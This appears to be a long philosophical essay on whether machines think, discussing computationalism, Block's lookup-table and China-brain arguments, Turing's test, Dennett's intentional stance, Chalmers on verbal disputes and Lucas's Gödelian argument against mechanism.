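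None of this implies that the roles are those of a program. A functionalist could hold that fear depends on continuously varying amounts of hormones, which no table of separate steps captures exactly. Computationalists add that, for thinking, the relations that matter are ones a program can specify. Jerry Fodor set out the best-known version in *The Language of Thought* (1975). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, to believe that there is a cat on the mat is to stand in a certain functional relation to an inner symbol that means "there is a cat on the mat". To hope so is to stand in a different relation to a symbol with the same meaning. On Fodor's view, reasoning is a process that changes these symbols based only on their syntax.

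### The paradox of mechanical reason

In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, Haugeland described a paradox in this account of reasoning. If reasoning is manipulating symbols, something has to manipulate them. If the symbols' meanings affect how it does this, the process seems not to be mechanical, since meanings exert no physical force. But if the meanings have no effect, the process seems not to be reasoning, since which moves are reasonable depends on what the symbols mean.

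The computer scientist John McCarthy copied out the second half of the paradox in his draft notes for a *Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1987). He answered that even people can't reason only by attending to meanings, citing Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts "if A then B" and also accepts A, but asks why he should accept B. Achilles adds the premise that if those two statements are true, then B is true. The Tortoise accepts that too, but again asks why he should accept B. However many premises Achilles adds, the Tortoise can ask for one more. So any reasoner must at some point draw the conclusion without first consulting a further thought that justifies it. McCarthy concluded that "at some point the logic must be built into the machinery."

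But which moves should the machinery make? The solution that Haugeland describes is to choose rules that mention only the shapes of symbols but never lead from truth to falsehood. Here are two such rules, in which X and Y stand for any statements, "→" can be read as "if … then", "∨" as "or", and "¬" as "not":

- If you have written X → Y and ¬Y, you may write ¬X.
- If you have written X ∨ Y and ¬X, you may write Y.

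Someone looking for a key could use them like this:

| Line | Symbols | Source | What the line means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P ∨ Q | Given | The key is in the drawer or in the coat. |
| 2 | P → R | Given | If the key is in the drawer, the drawer rattles. |
| 3 | ¬R | Given | The drawer doesn't rattle. |
| 4 | ¬P | First rule, lines 2 and 3 | The key isn't in the drawer. |
| 5 | Q | Second rule, lines 1 and 4 | The key is in the coat. |

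A clerk who had never heard of keys could write lines 4 and 5 by comparing shapes, yet both lines are true if the first three are. Suppose X → Y and ¬Y are true. If X were true, Y would be too, but it isn't, so ¬X is true. Similarly, if at least one of X and Y is true and X is not, then Y is. So each new line is true if the earlier ones are, however long the deduction. This holds whatever the letters stand for. If P is "Ann is in Paris", Q is "Ann is in Rome" and R is "Ann is in France", the same five lines show that Ann is in Rome.

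Haugeland sums this up in the advice that "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself." The manipulator doesn't use meanings, so it can be mechanical. But the meanings determine which rules are good, so its moves can still be reasonable. A machine that followed the rule "if you have written X → Y and Y, you may write X" would be just as mechanical, but it would reason badly. It would conclude from a rattling drawer that the key was inside, even if the noise came from some coins.

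This may seem to leave meaning with no causal role. McCarthy thought that asking whether thoughts cause anything in people was no more likely to be fruitful than asking whether the fact that 7 + 8 = 15 makes a calculator print "15". The fact doesn't move any electrons, but it does explain why an engineer who wanted correct sums built the circuit the way they did. A similar explanation for people would have to appeal to learning and natural selection instead of an engineer.

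The solution is also limited, because logic and arithmetic are special cases in which truth is all that matters. Haugeland points out that a sensible remark in conversation must also be relevant, worth making and not rude, and that many remarks, such as questions, are neither true nor false. He wondered what rules could preserve good sense as logical rules preserve truth, and regarded this as one of the deepest challenges for the view. Programmers never managed to write such rules down. Today's language models converse well, but their settings came from training, and there is no known proof, like the one for the two rules above, that their steps preserve truth or good sense.

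Finally, the deduction is about a key only because someone has said what P, Q and R stand for. Searle, who rejected the view, noted that its defenders try to explain how the brain processes its inner sentences, but leave open the separate problem of how those sentences get their meanings.

### Inner reasoners

An older explanation of why our thoughts follow rules of reason is that something inside us understands the thoughts and applies the rules to them. Haugeland compares this inner agent to a traffic policeman directing the thoughts. The explanation fails because the agent, or homunculus (Latin for "little man"), has to think to do its job. We would then have to explain its thinking, and a second homunculus inside the first would raise the same problem.

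Computationalists reply that inner agents are harmless if each is simpler than the one it helps to explain. To apply the second rule above, an agent must find a line containing "∨", check whether another line consists of "¬" followed by whatever stands to the left of the "∨", and copy out whatever stands to the right. We can give each of these jobs to a simpler agent that knows nothing about the others. The checking agent can hand its work to agents that each compare two marks and report "same" or "different", which a switch can do. Block describes the last operations in such an analysis as "so stupid" that nobody who appeals to them could be accused of assuming what they set out to explain.

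Breaking reasoning down like this ends the regress. It shows that a theory of reasoning does not need a hidden thinker, but it doesn't show that putting the stupid parts together produces a thinker. The Chinese room argument relies on this gap. The usual reply is that wholes often have properties that their parts lack, as a clock keeps time though none of its gears does. Thinking could arise in the same way, but defenders of the view still need to give a positive reason to believe that it does.

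### What "merely" means on this view

On this view, thinking still differs from merely running a program, but the difference lies in which kind of program is running, and "merely running a program" means running the wrong kind. In terms of the dilemma, the mark of thinking is a certain kind of inner process, which people have even though they are mechanisms, and which a machine could have too. Defenders accept that this mark does not separate people from machines, because they think the distinction should never have been drawn between the two.

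In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described a clear example of the wrong kind of program. It imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might answer, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" If it found no key word, it could go back to an earlier remark that contained "my" and ask about that. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, but people who set out to test the program soon exposed it. A behaviourist could therefore say that it lacked only the right behaviour.

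Block designed a machine to rule out that answer. It converses with a judge for an hour, and the two take turns typing one sentence at a time. Before the test, a huge team of programmers lists every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth from one of them, and so on until the hour is up. The machine has a sensible answer to whatever the judge says, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster," because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

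It is easy to estimate how large the list would be. Block takes from the psychologist George Miller the figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes, as he admits, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If any of these could come at each point, a conversation of n sentences has (10¹⁵)ⁿ possible versions. This exaggerates somewhat, since not every sentence is a sensible reply to every other. Block also describes a more economical machine that stores a branching tree with a single reply to each possible series of remarks from the judge. Only the judge's half of the conversation then multiplies the possibilities:

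| Sentences in the conversation | Conversations in the full list | Replies in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | 10⁴⁵ |
| 12 | 10¹⁸⁰ | 10⁹⁰ |
| 100 (about an hour) | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the full list becomes impossible to store after six sentences, and even the tree becomes impossible to store after twelve. Any real program that can talk sensibly for an hour on any topic must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations.

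Block thinks this does not weaken his argument. He is attacking the claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute it. Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of the paper, amended the claim by adding that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion of possibilities. But the amendment makes intelligence depend on how the system works inside, which is Block's point. The machine would fail a test of unlimited length, but so would any person, because people have limited lifespans.

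Block illustrates the point with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly while knowing almost nothing about chess. We ordinarily judge intelligence by performance, but we change our minds about this man when we find out how he does it. Block says the table machine's defect is that its way of processing information is too simple. It would be just as unintelligent, he says, if a cosmic accident had produced it and nobody had ever thought of its replies, so the copying is not quite what matters.

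He also denies that the argument is prejudiced against minds unlike ours. Suppose we meet Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and psychologists discover that they reason differently than we do. Perhaps one species applies rules of inference directly to sentences of ordinary language, while the other first translates the sentences into a more logical notation. It would be absurd to conclude that the Martians are unintelligent. The machine shows only that one kind of process does not produce intelligence, and many other kinds might produce it.

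Hauser's rule requires that a mark of thinking not exclude people, and this one doesn't seem to. You can think of objections to Block's argument, and nobody could have recorded them in your brain in advance. The mark also avoids the charge of being unobservable, because we can open a machine and study how it works. But Block does not say exactly what the table machine lacks. He suggests it may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, and admits he would like to be able to say more. Computationalists need to say more, since they hold that *some* program is enough for thought, and we can't identify that program just from a clear example of a wrong one.

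### A nation that runs a program

Functionalists cannot simply welcome Block's conclusion, because he is one of their critics. They had often answered strange counterexamples by saying that inner differences don't matter if they never affect behaviour, and the table machine rules out that answer. In *Troubles with Functionalism* Block argued that even the right inner organisation may not be enough. He imagines a robot that has the same machine table as you, but with little men in its head who each carry out one entry. In the passage *The China Brain* he replaces the little men with a billion Chinese citizens, who realise a human mind for an hour by using radios to communicate with one another and with an artificial body.

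If a mind is the right pattern of states, the nation has a mind for that hour, separate from the minds of its citizens, and it is in pain when something damages the artificial body. Block finds this very hard to believe. He accuses functionalism of "liberalism", which means attributing mental states to things that don't have them. Functionalists had accused behaviourism of the same thing.

Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that a billion people would be far too few. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their estimate that representing the complexity of a mind would take at least 10 to the power of 30 million little men. Numbers grow this large quickly when every combination needs its own instruction. A hundred million parts that can each be on or off have about that many combinations. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so our confidence that it has no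 mind is weak evidence that it lacks one. But the reply depends on giving each person one line of a table. If each person instead did the work of one neuron, about 86 billion people would be enough, and many readers will find it just as hard to believe that this nation feels pain.

The philosopher William Lycan tried to explain the intuition away. Someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing inside a person's brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they added up to an experience. Lycan thinks we make the same mistake with the nation, by looking at it from too close. Block concedes that this changes one's intuitions, but thinks he can avoid the problem with a robot controlled by a single little man, so that there is no crowd to distract us.

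A third option is to make functionalism less liberal. The blog post *China brain* describes a version that Piccinini proposed in 2020, which ties a mental state's role to the particular brain mechanisms that carry it out. A nation passing radio messages might then not have mental states. This gives up some of functionalism's appeal, because tying a role more closely to brain mechanisms makes it harder for an octopus or a computer to fill.

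The nation is a better objection to functionalism about experience than to functionalism about thought. Most people are sure that the nation would not feel anything, but it is less obvious that it could not work out where a key is. Block himself says in his paper on the table machine that *some* systems of little men manipulating symbols are intelligent. One system he excludes is a robot containing someone who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your psychology. When a question comes in, this person deduces from the manual what sound you would make, and the robot makes it. Block thinks the robot predicts your thoughts without having them, because its states don't affect one another in the way yours do. A functionalist can accept that standard, and the nation might meet it, because it runs your machine table directly.

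### Which thing is the thinker?

Suppose that running the right program does produce thought. Olson argues that there must then be something that thinks, just as there can't be movement unless something moves, and that philosophers have hardly ever asked what it would be. (The virtual-mind reply to Searle, which holds that the program creates a new agent, invites the same question.)

Olson thinks it is impossible to take seriously the idea that the program is the thinker, though it seems a natural candidate. A program in the ordinary sense is a sequence of instructions, which exists as soon as someone writes it down. If it were the thinker, there could be artificial thinkers in a world without computers. Defenders could reply that the program thinks only while it is running. But the same program can run on two computers at once, and the thinker in one might be happy while the thinker in the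 other is not. A single program cannot be both happy and not happy at the same time. The problem has practical relevance for language models, since companies run the same model in many conversations at once.

We could instead say the thinker is the electrical activity that occurs while the program runs. Olson objects that this confuses an activity with the thing that performs it, like confusing a dance with a dancer. Or the thinker might be a separate object made of the same matter as the computer, as some philosophers say a statue is distinct from its clay. But then the computer would have no thoughts despite being physically identical to something that thinks, and few believers in artificial intelligence would want to accept that.

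This leaves the computer itself, which Olson considers the best answer, though it has some odd consequences. Running the program for an hour would make an existing machine intelligent for that hour, rather than create a new thinker, and afterwards the machine would not be intelligent at all. A thinker also couldn't move to another computer when someone transferred its data, because the transfer wouldn't move the hardware. People who think that a person goes wherever their memories and character go will dislike this. But functionalism is a theory of what mental states are, and doesn't require any particular view of how thinkers persist through time. A functionalist can accept that the second computer has only acquired a copy of the first one's mind.

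It is harder to say which parts of the computer belong to the thinker. Nobody would include the keyboard. If we include only the parts directly involved in thinking, the thinker is a tangle of circuits weighing an ounce or two. By the same principle, a human thinker would consist of nerve cells and have no hands. If different parts of the brain are involved in seeing and remembering, the principle also implies that the thing that sees a face is not the thing that remembers the name.

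A functionalist might say that the question has no interesting answer, and that the computer, its circuits and other overlapping objects all think. Olson replies that mental properties would then be very unusual. Your brain and your whole body can't have the same weight, for example, and he finds it hard to think of any other familiar property that objects of such different sizes would share. He suspects that anyone who holds this view will end up treating talk of minds as just a useful way of speaking, in which case there would be no fact about whether computers think.

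His own comparison with timekeeping suggests an answer. A clock keeps time, and so does the same clock without its case. Timekeeping doesn't have boundaries as exact as those of weight, but whether something keeps time is still a matter of fact. If thinking is also a functional property, we should expect overlapping objects to share it. The functionalist would then have to accept that there are many thinkers where we ordinarily count one, most of them differing by no more than a fingernail or a screw. This matters more for thinkers than for clocks, because nobody needs to know how many timekeepers are on the wall, but each of us assumes there is only one thinker in our chair.

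## The view that there is no sharp line, and what use the distinction then has

Computationalists hold that running some programs amounts to thinking and running others does not, but even Block, who was sure that his table machine did not think, could not say exactly what it lacked. Perhaps there is no sharp line. On this view, "thinking" covers many abilities, and a system can have few or many of them, each to a greater or lesser degree. It is then easy to grant that machines think a little, but harder to say what remains of the distinction between a calculator and a person, and whether anyone needs it.

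### The calculator argument

At a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 1991, Hauser and Rapaport debated a short argument about Hauser's pocket calculator, which he named Cal:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Most people would accept each premise on its own but reject the conclusion. We all say that calculators add and multiply, and arithmetic has long been a standard example of reasoning. Hauser finds it ironic that philosophers once denied that animals have minds because animals can't do mathematics, while critics now deny that computers have minds because computers lack the feelings and senses that animals have.

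An opponent can reply that Cal only seems to calculate, because real calculation needs something more. Hauser considers consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity as candidates. He holds that any proposed requirement for thinking must not cast doubt on whether other people think. This rule excludes consciousness, and it excludes autonomy too. If my evidence that I have free will is that I feel free, I have such evidence only about myself, and if the feeling is not evidence, I have none about anyone.

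The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed causal links between a symbol and what it stands for, like those between the word "dog" and the sight of dogs, as a public sign of intentionality. Hauser replies that nobody can see a number. If meaning two by "2" requires only the ability to count something, a machine that counted its own key presses would qualify. Rapaport objected that a pocket calculator can't count its key presses, though he thought its buttons and display connected its numerals to its inner workings well enough for arithmetic.

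On the remaining requirement, unity, Hauser asks how many connected abilities a thinker needs, which ones, and why. He can't see why his laptop's other abilities should make its steps calculation if Cal's identical steps are not. He also thinks Cal's procedure need not be one that people normally use, since it is enough that he could carry out the steps by hand and would be calculating if he did.

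That last claim is doubtful. If nobody told him that the marks stood for numbers, he would be in the same position as Searle's man in the Chinese room. He would produce correct sums without knowing that they were sums. Rapaport described a similar case, in which someone who never learned to add follows instructions for pressing a calculator's buttons. According to Rapaport, this person is adding but can truthfully say that he doesn't know how.

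The first premise is open to the same doubt. Hauser means that *whatever* calculates thinks, but we are inclined to agree because *people* think when they calculate. Walking is exercise, and a clockwork toy walks, but the toy doesn't get any exercise. To block the argument this way, though, an opponent has to say what people bring to their sums that Cal doesn't. The difference is easy to state for the toy, which has no muscles to strengthen.

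### Minimal and maximal thinking

Rapaport first thought that Hauser was obviously wrong, but his colleagues persuaded him that Hauser was right. He decided that each reaction fitted a different sense of "thinking". A thing thinks in the minimal sense if it has at least one mental ability, and in the maximal sense only if it has all or most of them, connected with one another. The calculator Cal thinks in the minimal sense because it does arithmetic, but not in the maximal sense, because it can't set itself a problem or interpret its own answer, and it doesn't know what adding is.

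An ordinary personal computer does little better by this standard because, although it can do many things, its word processor and calculator are unconnected. Rapaport believes that all thinking is computing, but that some computing is not thinking. He says that a suitably programmed computer could think maximally.

Hauser replied that having more of something does not give its name a new meaning. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a drinking glass, but both contain water in the same sense. He added that the maximal standard excludes his cat, who knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out but could never hold a conversation. He seems right that the word has one meaning, because if thinking comes in degrees, as Rapaport says, there should be one thing that comes in degrees. But Rapaport can make his point without a second meaning, because differences of amount can matter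 a great deal, such as whether there is enough water to sail on.

Rapaport also asked how little a thing could do and still think. He imagined a calculator that can only add, then one that can only add 2 and 3, then a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, and finally a sheet of paper reading "2 + 3 = 5". He suspected that the boundary lies between devices that carry out steps and static texts, but admitted he would struggle to say exactly where. He compared this to the question of whether viruses are alive. Biologists can disagree about viruses and still agree that a dog is alive and a brick isn't.

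Distinguishing degrees of thinking settles most of the disagreement between Hauser and Rapaport, because they describe Cal's abilities in almost the same way. It doesn't settle Hauser's disagreement with Searle and Dretske, who deny that Cal has any mental abilities. If Searle and Dretske are right, adding more of what Cal has would never produce thought. Treating thinking as a matter of degree therefore assumes what they dispute, that a machine like Cal has at least a small amount of what thinking requires.

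### Turing's replacement for the question

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, tried to avoid this kind of dispute. He feared that defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use would mean answering the question of whether machines can think with an opinion poll, so he proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

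In one of Turing's sample exchanges for the imitation game, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, but a slow and slightly wrong answer helps a machine in this game because speed and accuracy would give it away. Turing admitted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do, and that such a machine might lose. This didn't trouble him as long as some machine could play well. His test therefore can't show that a machine doesn't think, and success is at most evidence that it does.

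Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

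Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks that this has come half true. He cites a 2025 paper by Jones and Bergen reporting that language models pass the test, and observes that much of the public already treats them as intelligent, though many experts do not. He explains the disagreement partly by how people question the machine. The same machine can pass with a "credulous" judge, who chats with it in a friendly way, and fail with an "incredulous" one, who probes for weaknesses and has a list of abilities in mind, such as making plans and revising beliefs.

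Rapaport concludes that whether something is intelligent depends on who is judging. He compares the test to a televised cooking contest, in which a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that others love. This describes well how people come to *call* something intelligent, but as an account of what intelligence is, it has trouble with cases where we change our minds. When we learn how Block's chess player managed against the grandmasters, we conclude that we were wrong about his chess, not that our tastes have changed. The incredulous judge's list also makes sense only if there is something to look for.

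### Dennett's stances and degrees of comprehension

Daniel Dennett also began from how we treat things, but he tried to explain why some ways of treating them work. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use what we know about its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as it was meant to, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals and expect it to do what is reasonable given them.

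Someone playing against a chess computer can predict that it will take her undefended queen, even though she can't calculate its electric currents and probably doesn't know its program. She does this by assuming that it wants to win and will move sensibly, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. He held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail in this way. By this standard a chess computer has some beliefs and desires, though far fewer than a person, and no particular number of them marks the point where real thinking begins.

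Daniel Dennett argued that competence does not require comprehension. Termites build elaborate mounds, although no termite has a plan of the mound, and a computer can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought that comprehension was built up from many smaller competences, and was not, as people tend to assume, a separate ingredient that produces competence. In the same way, the simple agents in a computational theory of reasoning together do what none can do alone. If so, comprehension comes in degrees. A four-year-old who says her father is a doctor understands part of what she is saying, and she will understand more of it at ten, but there is no particular day on which she begins to understand it.

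Critics charge that this makes thinking depend on what is convenient for the observer. We can adopt the intentional stance towards anything, even a stone, by saying that it wants to stay where it is. And a being that could predict what we do from physics alone would not need to mention our beliefs, so it might seem that for such a being we wouldn't have any.

Dennett replied that although we choose which stance to take, whether it works doesn't depend on us. Talking about what the stone wants doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't already predict from its weight. With people, the stance predicts a great deal. If a woman phones to say that she will be home by six with a bottle of wine, her husband can predict where she and a bottle will be, although he knows nothing about the particles involved. Dennett imagined Martians who could make such predictions using physics. They would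 predict each movement correctly but miss a pattern that exists even if nobody notices it, which is that she would have come home with the wine whether she took the bus, drove or walked.

The reply also explains how the stance can mislead us. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film of moving triangles and circles, and viewers can hardly help seeing the shapes as characters with motives. Those motives would not help anyone predict how the shapes would behave outside the film. Feeling compelled to adopt the stance is therefore poor evidence that it fits. We need to see whether it still predicts behavior in new situations.

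People can be wrong about which patterns exist, so on Dennett's view calling something a thinker is not merely a matter of convenience. But the patterns are in what a system does, and Block's lookup-table machine would show much the same ones as a person for an hour. Those who think that the inner process matters, as Block does, or the material, as Searle does, will say that Dennett has explained when it is useful to call something a thinker, but not what makes it one.

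### Banning the word

The second horn of the dilemma is that even if the distinction between thinking and running a program is coherent, nothing depends on it. One way to test this claim is to see what people still disagree about when they can't use the word "thinking".

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* develops this method from an example by William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

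Chalmers suggests that people who suspect a dispute is only about a word should ban that word and its near synonyms, then try to state some other disagreement that explains the original one. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word; otherwise it was probably verbal. He allows exceptions for a few words, with "conscious" and the moral "ought" among his candidates, that are so basic that we have no other words to explain what is at issue.

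If we ban the words "think", "understand", "intelligent" and "mind", Hauser and Rapaport have little left to dispute. They agree that the calculator Cal does arithmetic by following a procedure and can do almost nothing else, and an engineer could tell them whether it can count its key presses. But Searle and a functionalist would still disagree about whether organisation alone could make a machine conscious or make its symbols mean anything to it. According to Chalmers, we may have no more basic words in which to restate a dispute about consciousness, but that doesn't make it a dispute about words.

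People who disagree about whether a language model thinks may find, if they stop using the word "thinks", that they disagree about something more specific. Some might disagree about whether the model will solve the next problem, and others about whether to believe its answers or whether anyone could wrong it by switching it off. These disagreements need different evidence.

*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* accepts that the method is helpful but objects that Chalmers assumes we control what our words mean. Two philosophers can agree to say "thinking₁" and "thinking₂", but they can't make everyone else do so. Chalmers grants that words matter when they affect people's attitudes or when a law depends on them, and gives "torture" as an example. If a company says its product thinks, customers will probably expect good judgment from it, whatever the company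 meant. So we may still have reason to care who gets to use the word, even after separating the questions behind it.

### Predicting where a system will fail

A simple eight-digit calculator that divides 1 by 3 and then multiplies by 3 will often show 0.9999999. Someone who takes the intentional stance and treats it as a good mathematician will expect 1. That stance works well here until the machine reaches the limits of its design. We then need the design stance to predict and explain the error, which occurs because the calculator drops the digits it has no room for. Saying that the calculator doesn't really think doesn't explain the error, since that is equally true when it gets the answer right.

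A machine can have one ability and lack another that goes with it in people. Rapaport quotes a correspondent who, in early 2024, described asking ChatGPT for anagrams of "threads". It offered "struther", which isn't a word, has eight letters and contains neither an *a* nor a *d*. When he pointed out that "threads" has no *u*, it apologised and offered "struther" again. Yet he thought its six-page paper on the origins of the Russian Revolution would be difficult to tell from a person's. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the example doesn't show what they can't do now.

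We usually judge people's abilities by assuming such connections. Someone who writes well about the Russian Revolution can almost certainly see that there is no *u* in "threads". Rapaport's idea of maximal thinking is useful here, but only as a matter of degree: the more connected a system's abilities are, the more safely we can infer one success from another. A yes or no to "does it think?" would not have predicted both the good essay and the bad anagram. To predict failures, we need to know which abilities a system has, how far each extends, and whether it uses one to correct another.

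### Deciding whether to take its word

We trust a calculator's answers because calculators have a good record and we know roughly how they work. Deciding that a calculator thinks would not make it more reliable. The same is partly true of language models, but they are harder to judge because they write fluently about almost anything. Fluent, detailed writing is some evidence that a person has looked into the subject, but it is weaker evidence when it comes from a system trained to continue text. When Rapaport searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's automatic summary merged him with another man of the same name and described him as an actor, comedian and professor of science and technology policy.

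Here it helps to distinguish between producing an answer because it sounds right and producing it because the evidence supports it. A system can rely on evidence for some questions and on what sounds right for others, so this distinction applies to particular answers more than to whole machines. It is hard to draw from a conversation alone. Turing imagined a machine that has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" and is asked why it didn't write "a spring day". It replies that this wouldn't scan. That explanation is true only if the rhythm actually affected the choice.

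The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns when translating a text about the mathematician Vera T. Sós. It answered that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked Fortnow how he knew that this was the real explanation and not just further plausible-sounding text. People's explanations of their own behavior raise the same question. Some patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres invent reasons for what they do, and Rapaport suspects that the rest of us may often do so too.

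Fortnow could have tested ChatGPT's explanation by replacing "Vera" with a man's name, changing nothing else, and checking whether the pronouns changed. If they did, the explanation was right that the name had made a difference. If they didn't, it was false or at least incomplete. So the difference between giving the real reason and making one up is coherent and sometimes testable, even though the two may read exactly alike.

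Rapaport advises readers to treat all text critically, whoever or whatever produced it. That is sensible, but nobody has time to check everything, so we decide how much to check partly by what we know about the source. A system's record of accurate answers and some evidence of how it reaches them help more with that decision than a judgment about whether it thinks.

### What is owed to it

Most people would say that it is wrong to hurt Hauser's cat, which can't add, but that nobody can wrong his calculator, Cal, which adds perfectly. So if Cal has minimal thinking, minimal thinking isn't enough to explain what we owe to things. Maximal thinking is too strict a requirement, because it excludes the cat and human babies. The difference that seems to matter is whether the thing can suffer or enjoy anything or, on some views, whether it has wants that we could frustrate. Most people think the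 cat has both feelings and wants.

According to Chalmers, Dennett held that once we have settled what a system can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. On that view, a thorough enough study of the system would tell us all there is to know. Chalmers disagrees. He thinks two people could agree on everything else about a mouse and still disagree about whether it is conscious, and that their disagreement would be about a real matter of fact.

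If Chalmers is right, consciousness is the sort of mark that Hauser's rule forbids as a test of thinking. But the rule concerns how we recognise thinkers in cases where we are already confident, and what we owe to something can depend on facts we are unsure of. A cook who doesn't know whether lobsters feel pain still has a reason to kill a lobster quickly, because there is some evidence that it might feel pain, such as the way it reacts to injury. If nothing she could observe bore on the question, she would have no more reason to be careful with the lobster than with an inanimate object.

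## The view that thinking is not mechanical at all

Some philosophers keep the contrast between thinking and running a program by denying that human beings are mechanisms, at least when they think. They need an argument for this. Nobody has yet explained thought in physical terms, but that might only mean that the science is young.

### Descartes and Leibniz

René Descartes made an argument of this kind in 1637. He accepted that a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but he thought its parts would need a particular arrangement for each particular action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works in all kinds of situations. He concluded that in practice no machine could contain enough arrangements to deal with everything that happens in life, so its failures would eventually reveal that it was a machine.

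The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, replies that Descartes's argument sounds plausible only if we imagine a machine with a small number of possible states. A modern computer has so many that it could in principle respond to what would look like an unlimited range of situations. Turing's universal machine is a more direct answer, since it needs only a new program for a new task, not new parts. Descartes was right that a machine could not store a separate response to every situation, as the size of Block's table of conversations confirms. But a machine that follows a general procedure doesn't need to store them, just as an adding machine can handle sums that nobody has ever listed. Dreyfus thought the difference between people and machines might turn out to be a body that moves and acts, but that would not show that thinking isn't mechanical.

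Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that if a thinking machine were enlarged until we could walk around in it, as we can in a mill, we would find wheels and pulleys moving one another but never a perception. But an observer shrunk small enough to enter a living brain, as Lycan imagines, would see only molecules, because he would be too close to the parts to notice what they do together. Leibniz's example is more persuasive about conscious experience than about thinking, because it is harder to see how any arrangement of parts would add up to experience.

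### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) tried to replace such appeals to imagination with a proof. His argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements of arithmetic.

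He did this by assigning numbers to formulas and proofs, so that a claim about what the system can prove becomes a claim about numbers. He could then construct a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in this system." If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. But that contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

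Lucas applies this result to machines as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. With enough paper, we could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference.
2. The statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system.
3. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
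4. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So she can do something that the machine cannot, and it is not an adequate model of her mind.
6. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of her mind.

An obvious response is to add G to the machine's axioms, but this makes a different machine with a new unprovable sentence. We could also program the machine to keep adding such sentences forever. Lucas points out that this instruction is itself a finite rule, so the enlarged system also has its own G.

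Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once, and that people make mistakes too. Lucas answers that he is asking only whether people and machines are the same, not whether people are superior. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming one definite machine as the model of a mind. The mechanist loses if there is always something, however trivial, that the mind can do and the machine can't.

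The argument is weakest at step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and a system of ordinary strength can prove that conditional too. But it can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second theorem), because it could then combine the two results to prove G. So the mathematician does better than the machine only if she knows that the machine's system is consistent.

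She has good reason to think that textbook arithmetic is consistent, so she can assert its G. But this shows only that she is not a machine limited to textbook arithmetic, which nobody supposed she was. A system that represented *her* would have to prove every arithmetical statement she could ever accept. It might run to billions of lines, and she might not recognise it as a description of herself. To assert its G, she would have to know that it never leads to a contradiction. Lucas reports that the logician Hartley Rogers made the same demand. The argument works only if human beings can assert their own consistency and still be consistent.

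Lucas believes that we can consider ourselves consistent. He admits that people contradict themselves, but he regards this as a malfunction rather than the way they normally reason. Every statement is provable in an inconsistent formal system, whereas people won't assert just anything, and they withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He adds that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

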